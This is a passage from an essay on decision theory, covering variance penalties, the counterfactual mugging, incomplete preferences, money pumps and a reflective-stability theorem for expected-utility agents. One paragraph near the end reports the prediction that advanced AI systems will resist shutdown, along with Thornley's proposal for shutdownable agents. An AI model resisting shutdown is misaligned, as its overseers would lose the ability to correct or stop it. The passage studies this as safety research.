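This condition alone allows the multiplier to exceed 1. For example, learning a language might double the value of every later trip to a country where it is spoken. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that a reward without a multiplier may not be enough to express memoryless preferences, and that a plain sum requires a further axiom of additivity. Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom when γ(t) can be any non-negative number. Strictly, γ(t) must be positive, because a multiplier of zero would make good and bad continuations equally good.

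*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a 2021 result by Abel and others that starts from plans instead of histories. Someone divides the available plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and sometimes no Markov reward can give every acceptable plan a higher value than every unacceptable one. In one example, the agent acts in two situations and the acceptable plans are those that choose a different action in each, like a person who wants fish one evening and pasta the other, in either order. Recording the first choice solves this problem. In the other example, two plans differ only at a point that neither reaches, but just one of them is acceptable. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assumption, because the two plans lead to the same histories.

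Abel and Ho also point to later work by Bernardo Ávila Pires and others (2025), in which the agent tracks a running total and so can pursue goals such as keeping that total within a range.

### A penalty for variance

Remembering the past doesn't help an agent that cares about the spread of its payoffs across branches, because only one branch will happen. Suppose an agent scores a plan by its mean payoff minus 0.1 times the variance. A fair coin pays 10 on heads. On tails, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of paying 1 or 11.

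| Option | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss: plan to take 4 on tails | 7 | 9 | 6.10 |
| Before the toss: plan to gamble on tails | 8 | 16.5 | 6.35 |
| After tails: take 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| After tails: gamble | 6 | 25 | 3.5 |

The agent plans to gamble, but after tails it prefers the sure 4, even though it uses the same scoring rule at both times and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

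The plan's score is not the average of its scores on the two branches. The variance of the whole plan also includes the variance between the branches' means, so with equally likely branches

score = average of the branch scores − 0.1 × variance of the branch means.

If the agent plans to take 4, the branch scores are 10 and 4, which average 7, and the means are also 10 and 4, with a variance of 9. If it plans to gamble, the branch scores average 6.75, and the means are 10 and 6, with a variance of 4. Gambling therefore loses 0.25 in the average branch score but gains 0.5 in the variance term, because it brings the mean on tails closer to the payoff on heads. The size of this gain depends on the payoff on heads, so the agent plans to gamble only if heads pays more than 7.5.

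This violates the independence axiom, but an agent can dislike risk without violating it. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of the payoff values each extra unit of money less than the one before. The payoff on heads still adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, so it cancels when the agent compares them. This agent prefers the gamble both before the toss and after tails.

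Bowling and colleagues discuss a smaller problem with a variance penalty. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first payoff, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward that ignores the first payoff produces this behaviour. They attribute this to their fifth axiom and suggest having the agent track the first payoff. The agent can then carry out the best plan, but its preferences also violate independence, so they still don't fit expected utility. In the coin problem, the agent knows the whole history after tails and still disagrees with its plan.

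The complete class theorem also fails if we measure plans by these scores. Suppose the bets on rain and sun pay (10, 1) and (1, 10), and the safe action pays (4, 4). Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets gives a mean payoff of 5.5 in each state, but the variance of 20.25 reduces the score to about 3.5. No other mixture scores 4 in both states, so the safe action is undominated. Yet no prior makes it best, since under every prior one of the two bets has an average score of at least 5.5. The proof fails because randomising adds variance, so a mixture of two plans can score less than the average of their scores.

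If we go back to measuring plans by their expected payoffs, the theorem holds, but the agent may choose a dominated plan. With an even prior, it prefers the safe action to the coin toss, although the toss has a higher expected payoff in both states.

Folding back can still find the plan with the highest score, with one extra step. For a plan with payoff x and mean m, the score is the mean of x − 0.1x², plus 0.1m². Since m² is the highest value that 2cm − c² can take for any number c, the score is the highest value, over all c, of

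E[x − 0.1x² + 0.2cx] − 0.1c².

For a fixed c, the expectation is that of an ordinary utility function. The agent can therefore fold back the tree for each c and keep the best result. At that result, c equals the plan's mean. In the coin problem, c is 8 and the utility of x is 2.6x − 0.1x², so the gamble is worth 9.5 and the sure 4 is worth 8.8. An agent that starts afresh after tails uses a different c, so it changes its mind.

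In any single tree, the agent's best plan maximises the expected value of some utility function, but the function depends on the tree. It is also a strange function for money, since it falls once x exceeds 13. Large variances can even make this agent prefer a sure 0 to an even gamble on 0 and 30.

A limit on an average causes a similar problem. Suppose a taxi company allows an average of at most 1 risk point per call. Driving fast earns 20 and adds 2 points, while driving slowly earns 10 and adds 1. If every call has a passenger, the driver must drive slowly. If half of all calls are false alarms, with no earnings and no points, the driver can plan to drive fast whenever there is a passenger. But if the driver applies the limit afresh once a passenger appears, he drives slowly. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits can violate both independence and continuity.

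If a taxi always minimises expected risk and uses earnings only to break ties, its preferences satisfy independence but not continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, characterise when memoryless preferences of this kind require two or more rewards in strict order of priority. The best plans for such rewards keep many of the useful properties of the best plans for a single reward, which is not true when the agent must respect a limit.

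### The counterfactual mugging

Sometimes a payoff on one branch depends directly on what the agent would have done on another. The best-known example is the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. On heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

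Before the toss, planning to pay is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = 4,950, and planning to refuse is worth 0. After tails, paying is worth −100. The agent maximises expected utility both times. Its utility isn't separable across branches, because the payoff on heads depends on the action on tails. The two plans therefore have no outcome in common on heads, so the agent doesn't violate independence.

If heads and tails are the two states, the plan to pay yields (10,000, −100) and the plan to refuse yields (0, 0). Neither dominates the other. Paying is optimal if the prior probability of heads is at least about 1 per cent, and refusing is optimal if it is lower. So the complete class theorem applies but doesn't rule out either plan. The step from an undominated plan to Bayesian updating no longer holds, because after tails the posterior probability of tails is 1 whatever the prior was, and under that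 posterior refusing is better.

Redescribing the states doesn't settle whether to pay, because the answer depends on the description. If we treat the coin's odds as a known likelihood, there is only one state, and paying dominates refusing, with an expected payoff of 4,950 against 0. If we include the prediction in the state, refusing dominates paying, because once the coin and prediction are fixed, paying can only lose money. A state is supposed to be something the agent cannot influence. The prediction seems to qualify because it is made before the agent acts, but it always matches the agent's plan, which suggests that it is not part of the state.

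The argument for paying is that agents who pay do better on average. Before the toss, an agent would spend up to 4,950 to bind itself to pay, and an agent that pays when asked gets the same benefit for free. A resolute agent pays because it planned to, but if it hears of the game only after the coin has landed, it has no plan to carry out. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an essay on how theories of choice fit together, therefore distinguishes resolute agents from updateless ones, which choose their whole policy from a point of view before the observation and can do so even if they never made a plan at that time.

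The argument for refusing is that nothing the agent can do after tails will bring it the 10,000. To justify paying, it has to give weight to an outcome it knows did not happen. It can agree that being bound to pay would have been good and still see no reason to pay if it isn't bound.

An updateless agent also needs to know how early a point of view to plan from. Suppose the agent was equally likely to meet the first predictor or a second one, who also tosses a coin but on heads pays 10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first predictor, and on tails does nothing. Before the agent knows which one it will meet, planning to pay the first predictor is worth 4,950/2 = 2,475 and planning to refuse is worth 5,000/2 = 2,500, so it should plan to refuse. Once it knows it has met the first predictor, but before the toss, it should plan to pay.

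An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance still needs a way to score it. In a calculation from the same essay, the predictor pays only 250 on heads. An agent that values money linearly still plans to pay the 100 on tails, since this policy is worth 75 on average. A more cautious agent might give the better of two equally likely outcomes a weight of one quarter. It then values the policy at −100 + 350/4 = −12.5 and refuses to pay.

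### The parent's coin toss

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) defends agents whose preferences do not split across branches. They appear inconsistent only if we assume forward-looking choice, which Machina argues is inappropriate for them. They have already borne the risk on the branches that did not happen, and that risk can still matter to what they want now. After tails, the agent with the variance penalty should therefore keep comparing whole plans (6.35 against 6.10) and gamble as planned.

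His best-known example is a parent with one treat and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either directly. Expected utility cannot represent this preference if the only outcomes are "the first child gets the treat" and "the second child gets the treat", because the average of two equal values is no higher than either of them. Suppose the coin selects the first child. A parent who considers only what can still happen faces the original choice again, so they want to toss again, and the same happens after every toss. Machina's parent instead gives the first child the treat, because the second child has already had a fair chance.

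*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* describes a similar disagreement about planning. Brian Weatherson argues that if an agent faces only one real choice, what it should decide in advance must agree with what it should do when the time comes. Defenders of preferences over whole plans say these are different questions, because the agent evaluates the whole gamble in advance but only the remaining part later.

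### Redescribing the outcomes

A common reply to the parent's example is that the outcomes should include how the treat was awarded, because receiving it after a fair toss is not the same as receiving it through favouritism. If the parent gives the first outcome a higher utility, tossing the coin once and handing over the treat maximises expected utility. This reply works because whether a toss took place is part of the history, like the best day so far, so the parent can keep track of it and folding back gives the right plan.

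Redescription works less well for the variance penalty. We could describe an outcome as receiving x while following a plan with mean m, and give it a utility of x − 0.1(x − m)². Each plan's expected utility then equals its score. But in the coin problem, the gamble and the sure 4 are both worth 3.1 after tails. Planning to gamble is better only because of what happens on heads, where the payoff of 10 is worth 9.6 if the agent would have gambled on tails and 9.1 if it would have taken the 4. This makes the problem a version of the counterfactual mugging. If the sure payment were 4.1, the agent would still plan to gamble, but on tails the sure payment would be worth more even under the new utilities.

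If we can redescribe outcomes however we like, every plan maximises expected utility. We include the agent's actions in the outcome, then assign a utility of 1 to outcomes in which it follows the plan and 0 to all others. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of this kind makes the reward hypothesis trivially true for any fixed way of behaving. If the plan is to buy a forecast and then ignore it, a walker who does so gets the highest possible utility in every state. Dominance then doesn't rule out any plan, as was also the case when the agent considered every computable environment.

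Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine several attempts to use the strategy more carefully. One concerns a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953, with payoffs in millions of francs:

- *First choice*: 100 for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 500, an 89 per cent chance of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
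- *Second choice*: an 11 per cent chance of 100, or a 10 per cent chance of 500.

Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the chance of 500 in the second. This violates independence, because the choices differ only in the result of an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which is 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Defenders of expected utility reply that someone who turns down a certain 100 and gets nothing also feels regret, so this "nothing" is a different outcome from the one in the second choice.

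Baccelli and Mongin find this unsatisfactory. It is incomplete, because someone who takes the 100 may also regret missing the 500. It also saves the independence axiom only by making it irrelevant, since the axiom does not connect the two choices once the outcomes differ, and so neither rules out Allais's pair nor supports it. When they develop the idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, it can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

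Philosophers have proposed rules for when we may treat two outcomes as different. John Broome allows it only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Another rule, which Lara Buchak draws from James Dreier's work, allows it only if the agent actually does prefer one. Baccelli and Mongin favour the second rule, because a preference that would make the agent's choices rational may not be one that the agent has. The second rule can be hard to check, since someone who mentions regret may not divide up the outcomes as the theorist does. Under either rule, the parent can easily appeal to fairness. An agent that says it cares only about money has a harder time explaining why 4 is worth less to it when heads would have paid 10.

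### Utilities at the ends of the tree

Suppose we have settled on a description of the outcomes, and the agent cares only about how likely each plan makes each outcome. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, shows that even then we cannot always assign a utility to each end of the tree and let the agent maximise expected utility.

In Perea's games, the other players' plans take the place of states, and a player ranks their own plans under every possible belief about the others. Perea compares two conditions. The weaker one requires the ranking of two plans to depend only on how likely each plan is to lead to each end of the game. The stronger one requires all the rankings to follow expected utility, with a single utility function on those ends.

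The stronger condition implies the weaker one, and Perea proves that the two are equivalent if the player has only two plans, if everyone observes all past choices, or if there are only two players and both have perfect recall. The theorem assumes that the player's rankings fit expected utility with a separate utility for each combination of plans, and that none of the player's plans is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some. If we count nature as the other player, the third case covers an agent that never forgets and faces only a state that nature fixed at the start, so utilities at the ends of the tree are enough for that agent.

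When there are three players who do not observe everything, a player's rankings can satisfy the weaker condition but not the stronger one. In Perea's example, one player's rankings imply that an end W is as good as X, and X as good as Z, but also that W is better than Y, and Y better than Z. No utility function can represent these rankings. The weaker condition allows them because it requires differences in value to add up only within each pair of plans, and the judgements about X come from ranking a different pair than the judgements about Y. The stronger condition excludes them because it requires differences in value to add up across all the plans, so the amount by which W is better than Z must be the same whether we calculate it through X or through Y.

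The theorem does not cover the variance penalty, which depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes but cannot be written as an expected utility. It does not cover the counterfactual mugging either, because Perea's player compares plans under a fixed belief about what the others do, while the predictor's behaviour changes with the plan.

Perea also describes someone who leaves an argument with a friend, Barbara, and decides whether to slam the door. They want to slam it if they think Barbara would have started shouting had they stayed, and to leave quietly if they think she would not. Once they have left, what Barbara would have done does not affect where the game ends, so no utilities assigned to its endpoints can represent this preference. A suitable utility function exists if outcomes include what Barbara would have done. But the choice at the door still depends on a part of the tree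 that the person can no longer reach, which Hammond's second premise forbids.

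## When no utility function is given

The complete class theorem starts from payoffs and derives a prior. Some writers have cited it for the stronger conclusion that any agent which avoids dominated choices behaves as if it maximised expected utility. But this conclusion also requires an explanation of why the agent has a utility function.

### The theorem as a foundation

In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski looks for an argument for Bayesian decision theory that shows an agent what it stands to gain. He accepts that money pumps, which use a series of trades to exploit a flaw in an agent's preferences, sometimes describe a real problem. For example, someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry might keep switching and never eat any. But he objects to money pumps for much the same reasons he objects to Dutch books, and prefers the complete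 class theorem because it points to a better plan for the decisions an agent actually faces.

He also sketches how to start without numerical payoffs. Suppose that in each state, the agent can only rank its options and lotteries between them. If each ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem gives the payoffs that the complete class theorem needs.

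Demski weakens the assumptions by including the coin tosses behind each lottery in the state. He claims that any violation of independence then leads to a dominated plan. To drop the continuity assumption, he uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato that allows infinite payoffs.

One reader asks how the step about independence works, and it seems to need a further premise. The step is simple when the options are certain outcomes. An agent that prefers apples to bananas but plans to take a banana if a coin lands heads can improve its plan on heads and lose nothing on tails. Allais's two choices are harder. If we replace the probabilities with 100 numbered tickets, the option with a chance of 500 million is better on ten tickets, worse on one and equal on the other 89 in both choices. So neither of the choices that Allais thought reasonable is dominated, although together they violate independence.

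The sketch also keeps completeness, because it assumes that the agent can rank all its options in each state.

### Indifference and gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, centres his objection on completeness. He argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated choices. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from conditions on preferences, but do not involve dominated choices. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but constrain only the agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem concerns dominated plans, but assumes complete and transitive preferences over the agent's actions in each state.

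Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out that an agent may instead have a preferential gap, in which it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. We can tell a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. Having to choose one of them does not turn the gap into indifference.

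*Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function can represent such preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, so those two would have equal utility.

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader offers a small theorem. Suppose that for every pair of situations, there is an amount of money an agent would pay to move from the first to the second. If no cycle of moves can extract money from the agent, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replies that this rules out only cycles, which is weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The reader acknowledges that having a price for every move assumes completeness. The two agree on the mathematics, but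 the reader thinks it is acceptable for an informal summary of a theorem to leave out some of its assumptions. Another reader thinks Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness.

### A gap in a decision tree

We can test the objection with a tree like the earlier walk without a forecast, based on an example by Huntley and Troffaes. Suppose there are two states, and the agent can either take Z, which gives (4, 4), or go on to a second choice between X, which gives (3, 3), and Y, which gives (6, 0). The agent assigns no probabilities to the states and prefers one option to another only if the first dominates the second.

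The agent prefers Z to X but has no preference between Y and either of them. These are gaps, because raising Z to (4.1, 4.1) would still not make it better than Y. As in the walk, the agent rules out X at the start but finds it acceptable at the second choice, where Z is no longer available. If the agent goes on and takes X, it gets 3 in both states when Z would have given it 4.

An agent can also have these preferences if it has a range of priors rather than no probabilities at all. Suppose its priors for the first state range from 0.4 to 0.8, and it prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected payoff under every prior. It then prefers Z to X and has gaps between Y and the other two.

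The tree has the same form as a money pump against incomplete preferences that Ruth Chang suggested and Gustafsson later discussed. An agent with the egg may exchange it for the album, and then the album for a slightly less valuable egg. Thornley calls this pump non-forcing because the agent's preferences never compel it to make the exchange that leaves it worse off.

Because the payoffs are given, the complete class theorem still applies. Taking Z is the best plan if the probability of the first state is at most 2/3, and going on to take Y is best if that probability is at least 2/3. X is never best. An agent that ends up with Z or Y therefore acts like an expected-utility maximiser in this tree, although no utility function and prior represent its preferences. Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps does not maximise expected utility is about those preferences, which we may be able to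 identify only by comparing the agent's choices in several trees.

### Never taking less than one has passed up

Thornley suggests that an agent with gaps never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. In our tree, an agent that follows this policy and passes up Z has to take Y.

If the agent knows the tree, can predict its later choices and has transitive strict preferences, the policy never requires it to act against its preferences. Such an agent goes on to the second choice only if at least one option there is not worse than Z. Suppose the policy rules out one of the later options because it is worse than Z, and so requires the other. If the required option were worse than the excluded one, then by transitivity it would also be worse than Z. Both later options would then be worse than Z, and the agent would not have gone on.

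*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), by Sami Petersen, applies a similar idea to whole plans. When the agent chooses among acceptable plans, it avoids any that are worse than a plan it has already passed up. The paper distinguishes two standards for such a rule. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. An agent with no rule about its past may still be unexploitable, since nothing forces it to take X, but it is not opportunistic.

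Comparing plans helps in the pizza example, where someone holding a mushroom pizza can exchange it for anchovy and then exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. A person who accepts only trades they strictly prefer keeps the mushroom, although two trades would get them the pepperoni. They have not yet turned down any option, so Thornley's policy does not tell them to trade. A rule that compares plans excludes keeping the mushroom, because it is a worse plan than trading twice.

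*Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. Thornley replies that the argument applies only to agents that judge each trade on its own, and that agents following other rules avoid dominated choices without completing their preferences.

### The price of looking back

Both rules give up forward-looking choice. After passing up Z, the agent must take Y, but if it starts with only X and Y, it may take either, even though its options and preferences are the same in both cases.

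Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to exclude X at the second choice, because no option still available dominates it. He thinks it should no longer matter to the agent that Z was available earlier. His money pump relies on decision-tree separability, which he defends with a separate argument. That argument, rather than the money pump itself, rules out Thornley's policy.

Thornley distinguishes what rationality requires from what advanced AI systems will do. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, a system might still follow the policy because doing so lets it avoid dominated choices without acting against its preferences.

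Huntley and Troffaes mention a proposal by Teddy Seidenfeld that keeps forward-looking choice. When several later options are acceptable, the agent treats its own choice among them as a chance event about which it knows nothing. In our tree, going on may then pay 3 or 6 in the first state and 3 or 0 in the second. A sure 4 does not dominate this, so the agent may still go on and end up with X. The proposal works better with a criterion that is more cautious about unknown events. For example, an agent that judges options by their worst case would take Z.

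A policy about options already passed up is not enough if chance decides which options the agent gets. Suppose the agent chooses between Y and Z if a fair coin lands heads, and between X and Y if it lands tails. Both options are acceptable in each case. If the agent takes Y on heads and X on tails, its expected payoffs before the toss are (4.5, 1.5). Taking Z on heads and Y on tails gives (5, 2), which is better in both states.

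If the coin lands tails, the agent has not passed up Z, because Z was never available. To avoid the dominated plan, the agent has to compare whole plans before the toss. Whether it may take X on tails then depends on what it would have done on heads, much as the resolute agent's bet in the Ellsberg urn depended on what yellow would have paid.

Critics also worry about trammelling, in which the gaps disappear in practice because every option the agent passes up rules out others later. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reader argues that Petersen's rule only moves all the trammelling to the first step, when the agent chooses its plan. The complete class theorem gives this objection some support. If the payoffs are given and the agent treats all its future choices as one finite tree, any undominated plan for that tree is Bayes-optimal under a single prior. The agent can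 still have gaps when it chooses the plan, but its later choices will not show them.

The objection matters for a proposal about AI systems. People have used coherence arguments to predict that advanced systems will maximise expected utility and therefore resist shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training systems to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such a system would have no preference about when it is shut down. He proves that these preferences, together with other conditions, make an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, and he argues that such agents would still be useful. The design deliberately includes incomplete preferences, so it would be a problem if they disappeared once the agent began to plan.

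### Choosing a successor

The April 2026 LessWrong article *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* uses two axioms about an agent's behaviour. It assumes neither a utility function nor a ranking of options.

The first axiom, consequentialism, differs slightly from both earlier ideas with that name. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, with one lottery for each available action. The agent's behaviour is consequentialist if the list alone determines the probability with which it takes each action. This allows very strange behaviour, such as always taking the first action on the list.

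The second axiom, reflective stability, concerns a leader who must appoint a successor. Chance then selects a scenario, with probabilities that do not depend on the appointment, and the successor acts in it. A candidate is valid if, in every possible scenario, it would produce the same lottery over outcomes as the leader would. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever a valid candidate is available, the leader's appointment leads to the same overall lottery as appointing a valid candidate would.

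The agent with the variance penalty from the last section fails this test. After tails, a leader with this penalty would take the sure 4, so a candidate who does the same is valid. But before the toss, the leader prefers the plan of gambling after tails, so it appoints a candidate who will gamble.

In *Reflective stability*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives another example. An agent that accepts anything with a high enough expected utility approves of a successor like itself, but it may also appoint one that maximises expected utility, so it is not reflectively stable.

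### From successors to utilities

In scenario A, the first action yields an apple and the second a banana. In scenario B, the order is reversed. A leader who always chooses the first action therefore gets an apple in A and a banana in B. The table shows two appointments, each followed by a fair coin toss that selects the scenario.

| Possible scenarios | First candidate | Second candidate | Valid candidate |
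|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Apple in A, banana in B | Apple in both | First |
| A, or one where every action yields an apple | Banana in A, apple in the other | Apple in both | Second |

In both rows, the first candidate gives an even chance of an apple or a banana, and the second candidate gives an apple for certain. Because the leader faces the same list of lotteries in both rows, the first axiom requires it to reach the same result. But the second axiom requires the even chance in the first row and the certain apple in the second row. So a leader that takes the apple in A and the banana in B cannot satisfy both axioms.

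The proof extends this to outcomes of any kind. We represent each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. In each scenario, we draw an arrow from the lottery the leader reaches to every other lottery it could have reached, so each arrow represents a change the leader rejects. The argument has three steps.

1. No two arrows point in exactly opposite directions, even if they come from different scenarios. Otherwise we could construct two appointments like those in the table. It follows that the leader never randomises between different lotteries, because arrows would lead in both directions from the mixture.
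2. Any weighted average of two arrows is also an arrow. Suppose chance selects one of two scenarios, and a candidate departs from the leader's behaviour along an arrow in each. The candidate's overall result then departs along the weighted average of the arrows. A reflectively stable leader rejects this candidate in favour of a valid one, so the average is a change it rejects.
3. The arrows therefore form a convex set. The same arrows reversed form another, and the two sets do not overlap. A plane through zero separates them, and the direction perpendicular to it assigns a number to each outcome. These numbers are the utilities, and the leader always reaches a lottery with the highest available expected utility.

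Some arrows may lie in the plane, in which case lotteries tie for the highest expected utility. The argument then applies again within the plane and gives a second utility function to break these ties. If ties remain, a third function breaks them, and so on. The theorem's version of expected utility therefore includes a strict order of tie-breakers, and the agent is never indifferent between different lotteries.

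The converse is easier to prove. If the leader maximises expected utility in this sense, a valid candidate does at least as well as any other in every scenario. The candidate therefore also does at least as well on the weighted average over scenarios, so the leader has no reason to appoint someone who would produce a different result.

The complete class theorem also uses a separating plane, but it takes the payoffs as given and derives probabilities for the states from the plane. The theorem about successors uses the plane to derive payoffs from given probabilities, so it supplies utilities but does not show why an agent should have a prior.

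### What the two axioms assume

The first axiom requires the agent's behaviour to be settled for every possible list of lotteries, regardless of the past. An agent following Thornley's policy violates it, because its choice between X and Y depends on whether it has passed up Z. The axiom also applies to the appointment, so the leader must judge candidates only by the overall lotteries they lead to. Together with reflective stability, this requirement comes close to Hammond's premises. The theorem does not refute someone who rejects forward-looking choice.

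Stability does constrain agents that have gaps in their preferences and ignore the past. Suppose an agent prefers Z to X, but habitually chooses Y over Z and X over Y. A coin flip will decide which of these two choices its successor faces. A successor with the same habits will end up with Y or X with equal probability, while one with the opposite habits will end up with Z or Y. If the agent prefers the second lottery because Z is better than X, it will appoint a successor unlike itself. To be stable, the agent must make choices that fit some utility function, whether or not it regards the options as comparable.

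The article defends reflective stability by pointing out that an organisation whose leaders appoint people unlike themselves will not keep its way of behaving. But this does not show that such an organisation will end up maximising expected utility, since each new leader may change the organisation's behaviour in a different way. Nor does it show that change is a mistake, since the leader with the variance penalty gets the result it prefers by appointing someone who will act differently.

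The axiom also requires that the choice of successor does not affect which scenario comes up. The counterfactual mugging violates this condition, because the predictor's payment depends on what the successor would do. A leader who would refuse to pay on tails could still have good reason to appoint a successor who would pay.

In the comments on the article, a reader argues that the first axiom is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an outcome includes the action that led to it, because any agent then judges actions by their outcomes. If outcomes include only consequences, people often violate the axiom, because someone may want to climb a mountain for the sake of climbing it, or move their legs after a long flight. The author replies that outcomes cannot include actions, because the theorem needs every action to be able to lead to every outcome, and climbing a mountain cannot lead to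 an outcome in which nobody climbed it. The author suggests treating the climb as a consequence of many smaller movements, but concedes that the theorem fails if we insist on caring about the actions themselves. Schwarz raised a similar difficulty for arguments that place the same outcome in many different decision trees.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* also acknowledges that people choose successors no more often than they encounter money pumps. The hope is that something like the theorem applies to thinking, because someone who settles on a plan is in effect choosing how their later self will act. But people rarely consider every scenario before they think, they may care about their thoughts for their own sake, and thinking can change what they expect to observe. The paper presents the theorem as a step towards a theory that accounts for an agent's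 internal structure, which might eventually help in designing altruistic AI systems.
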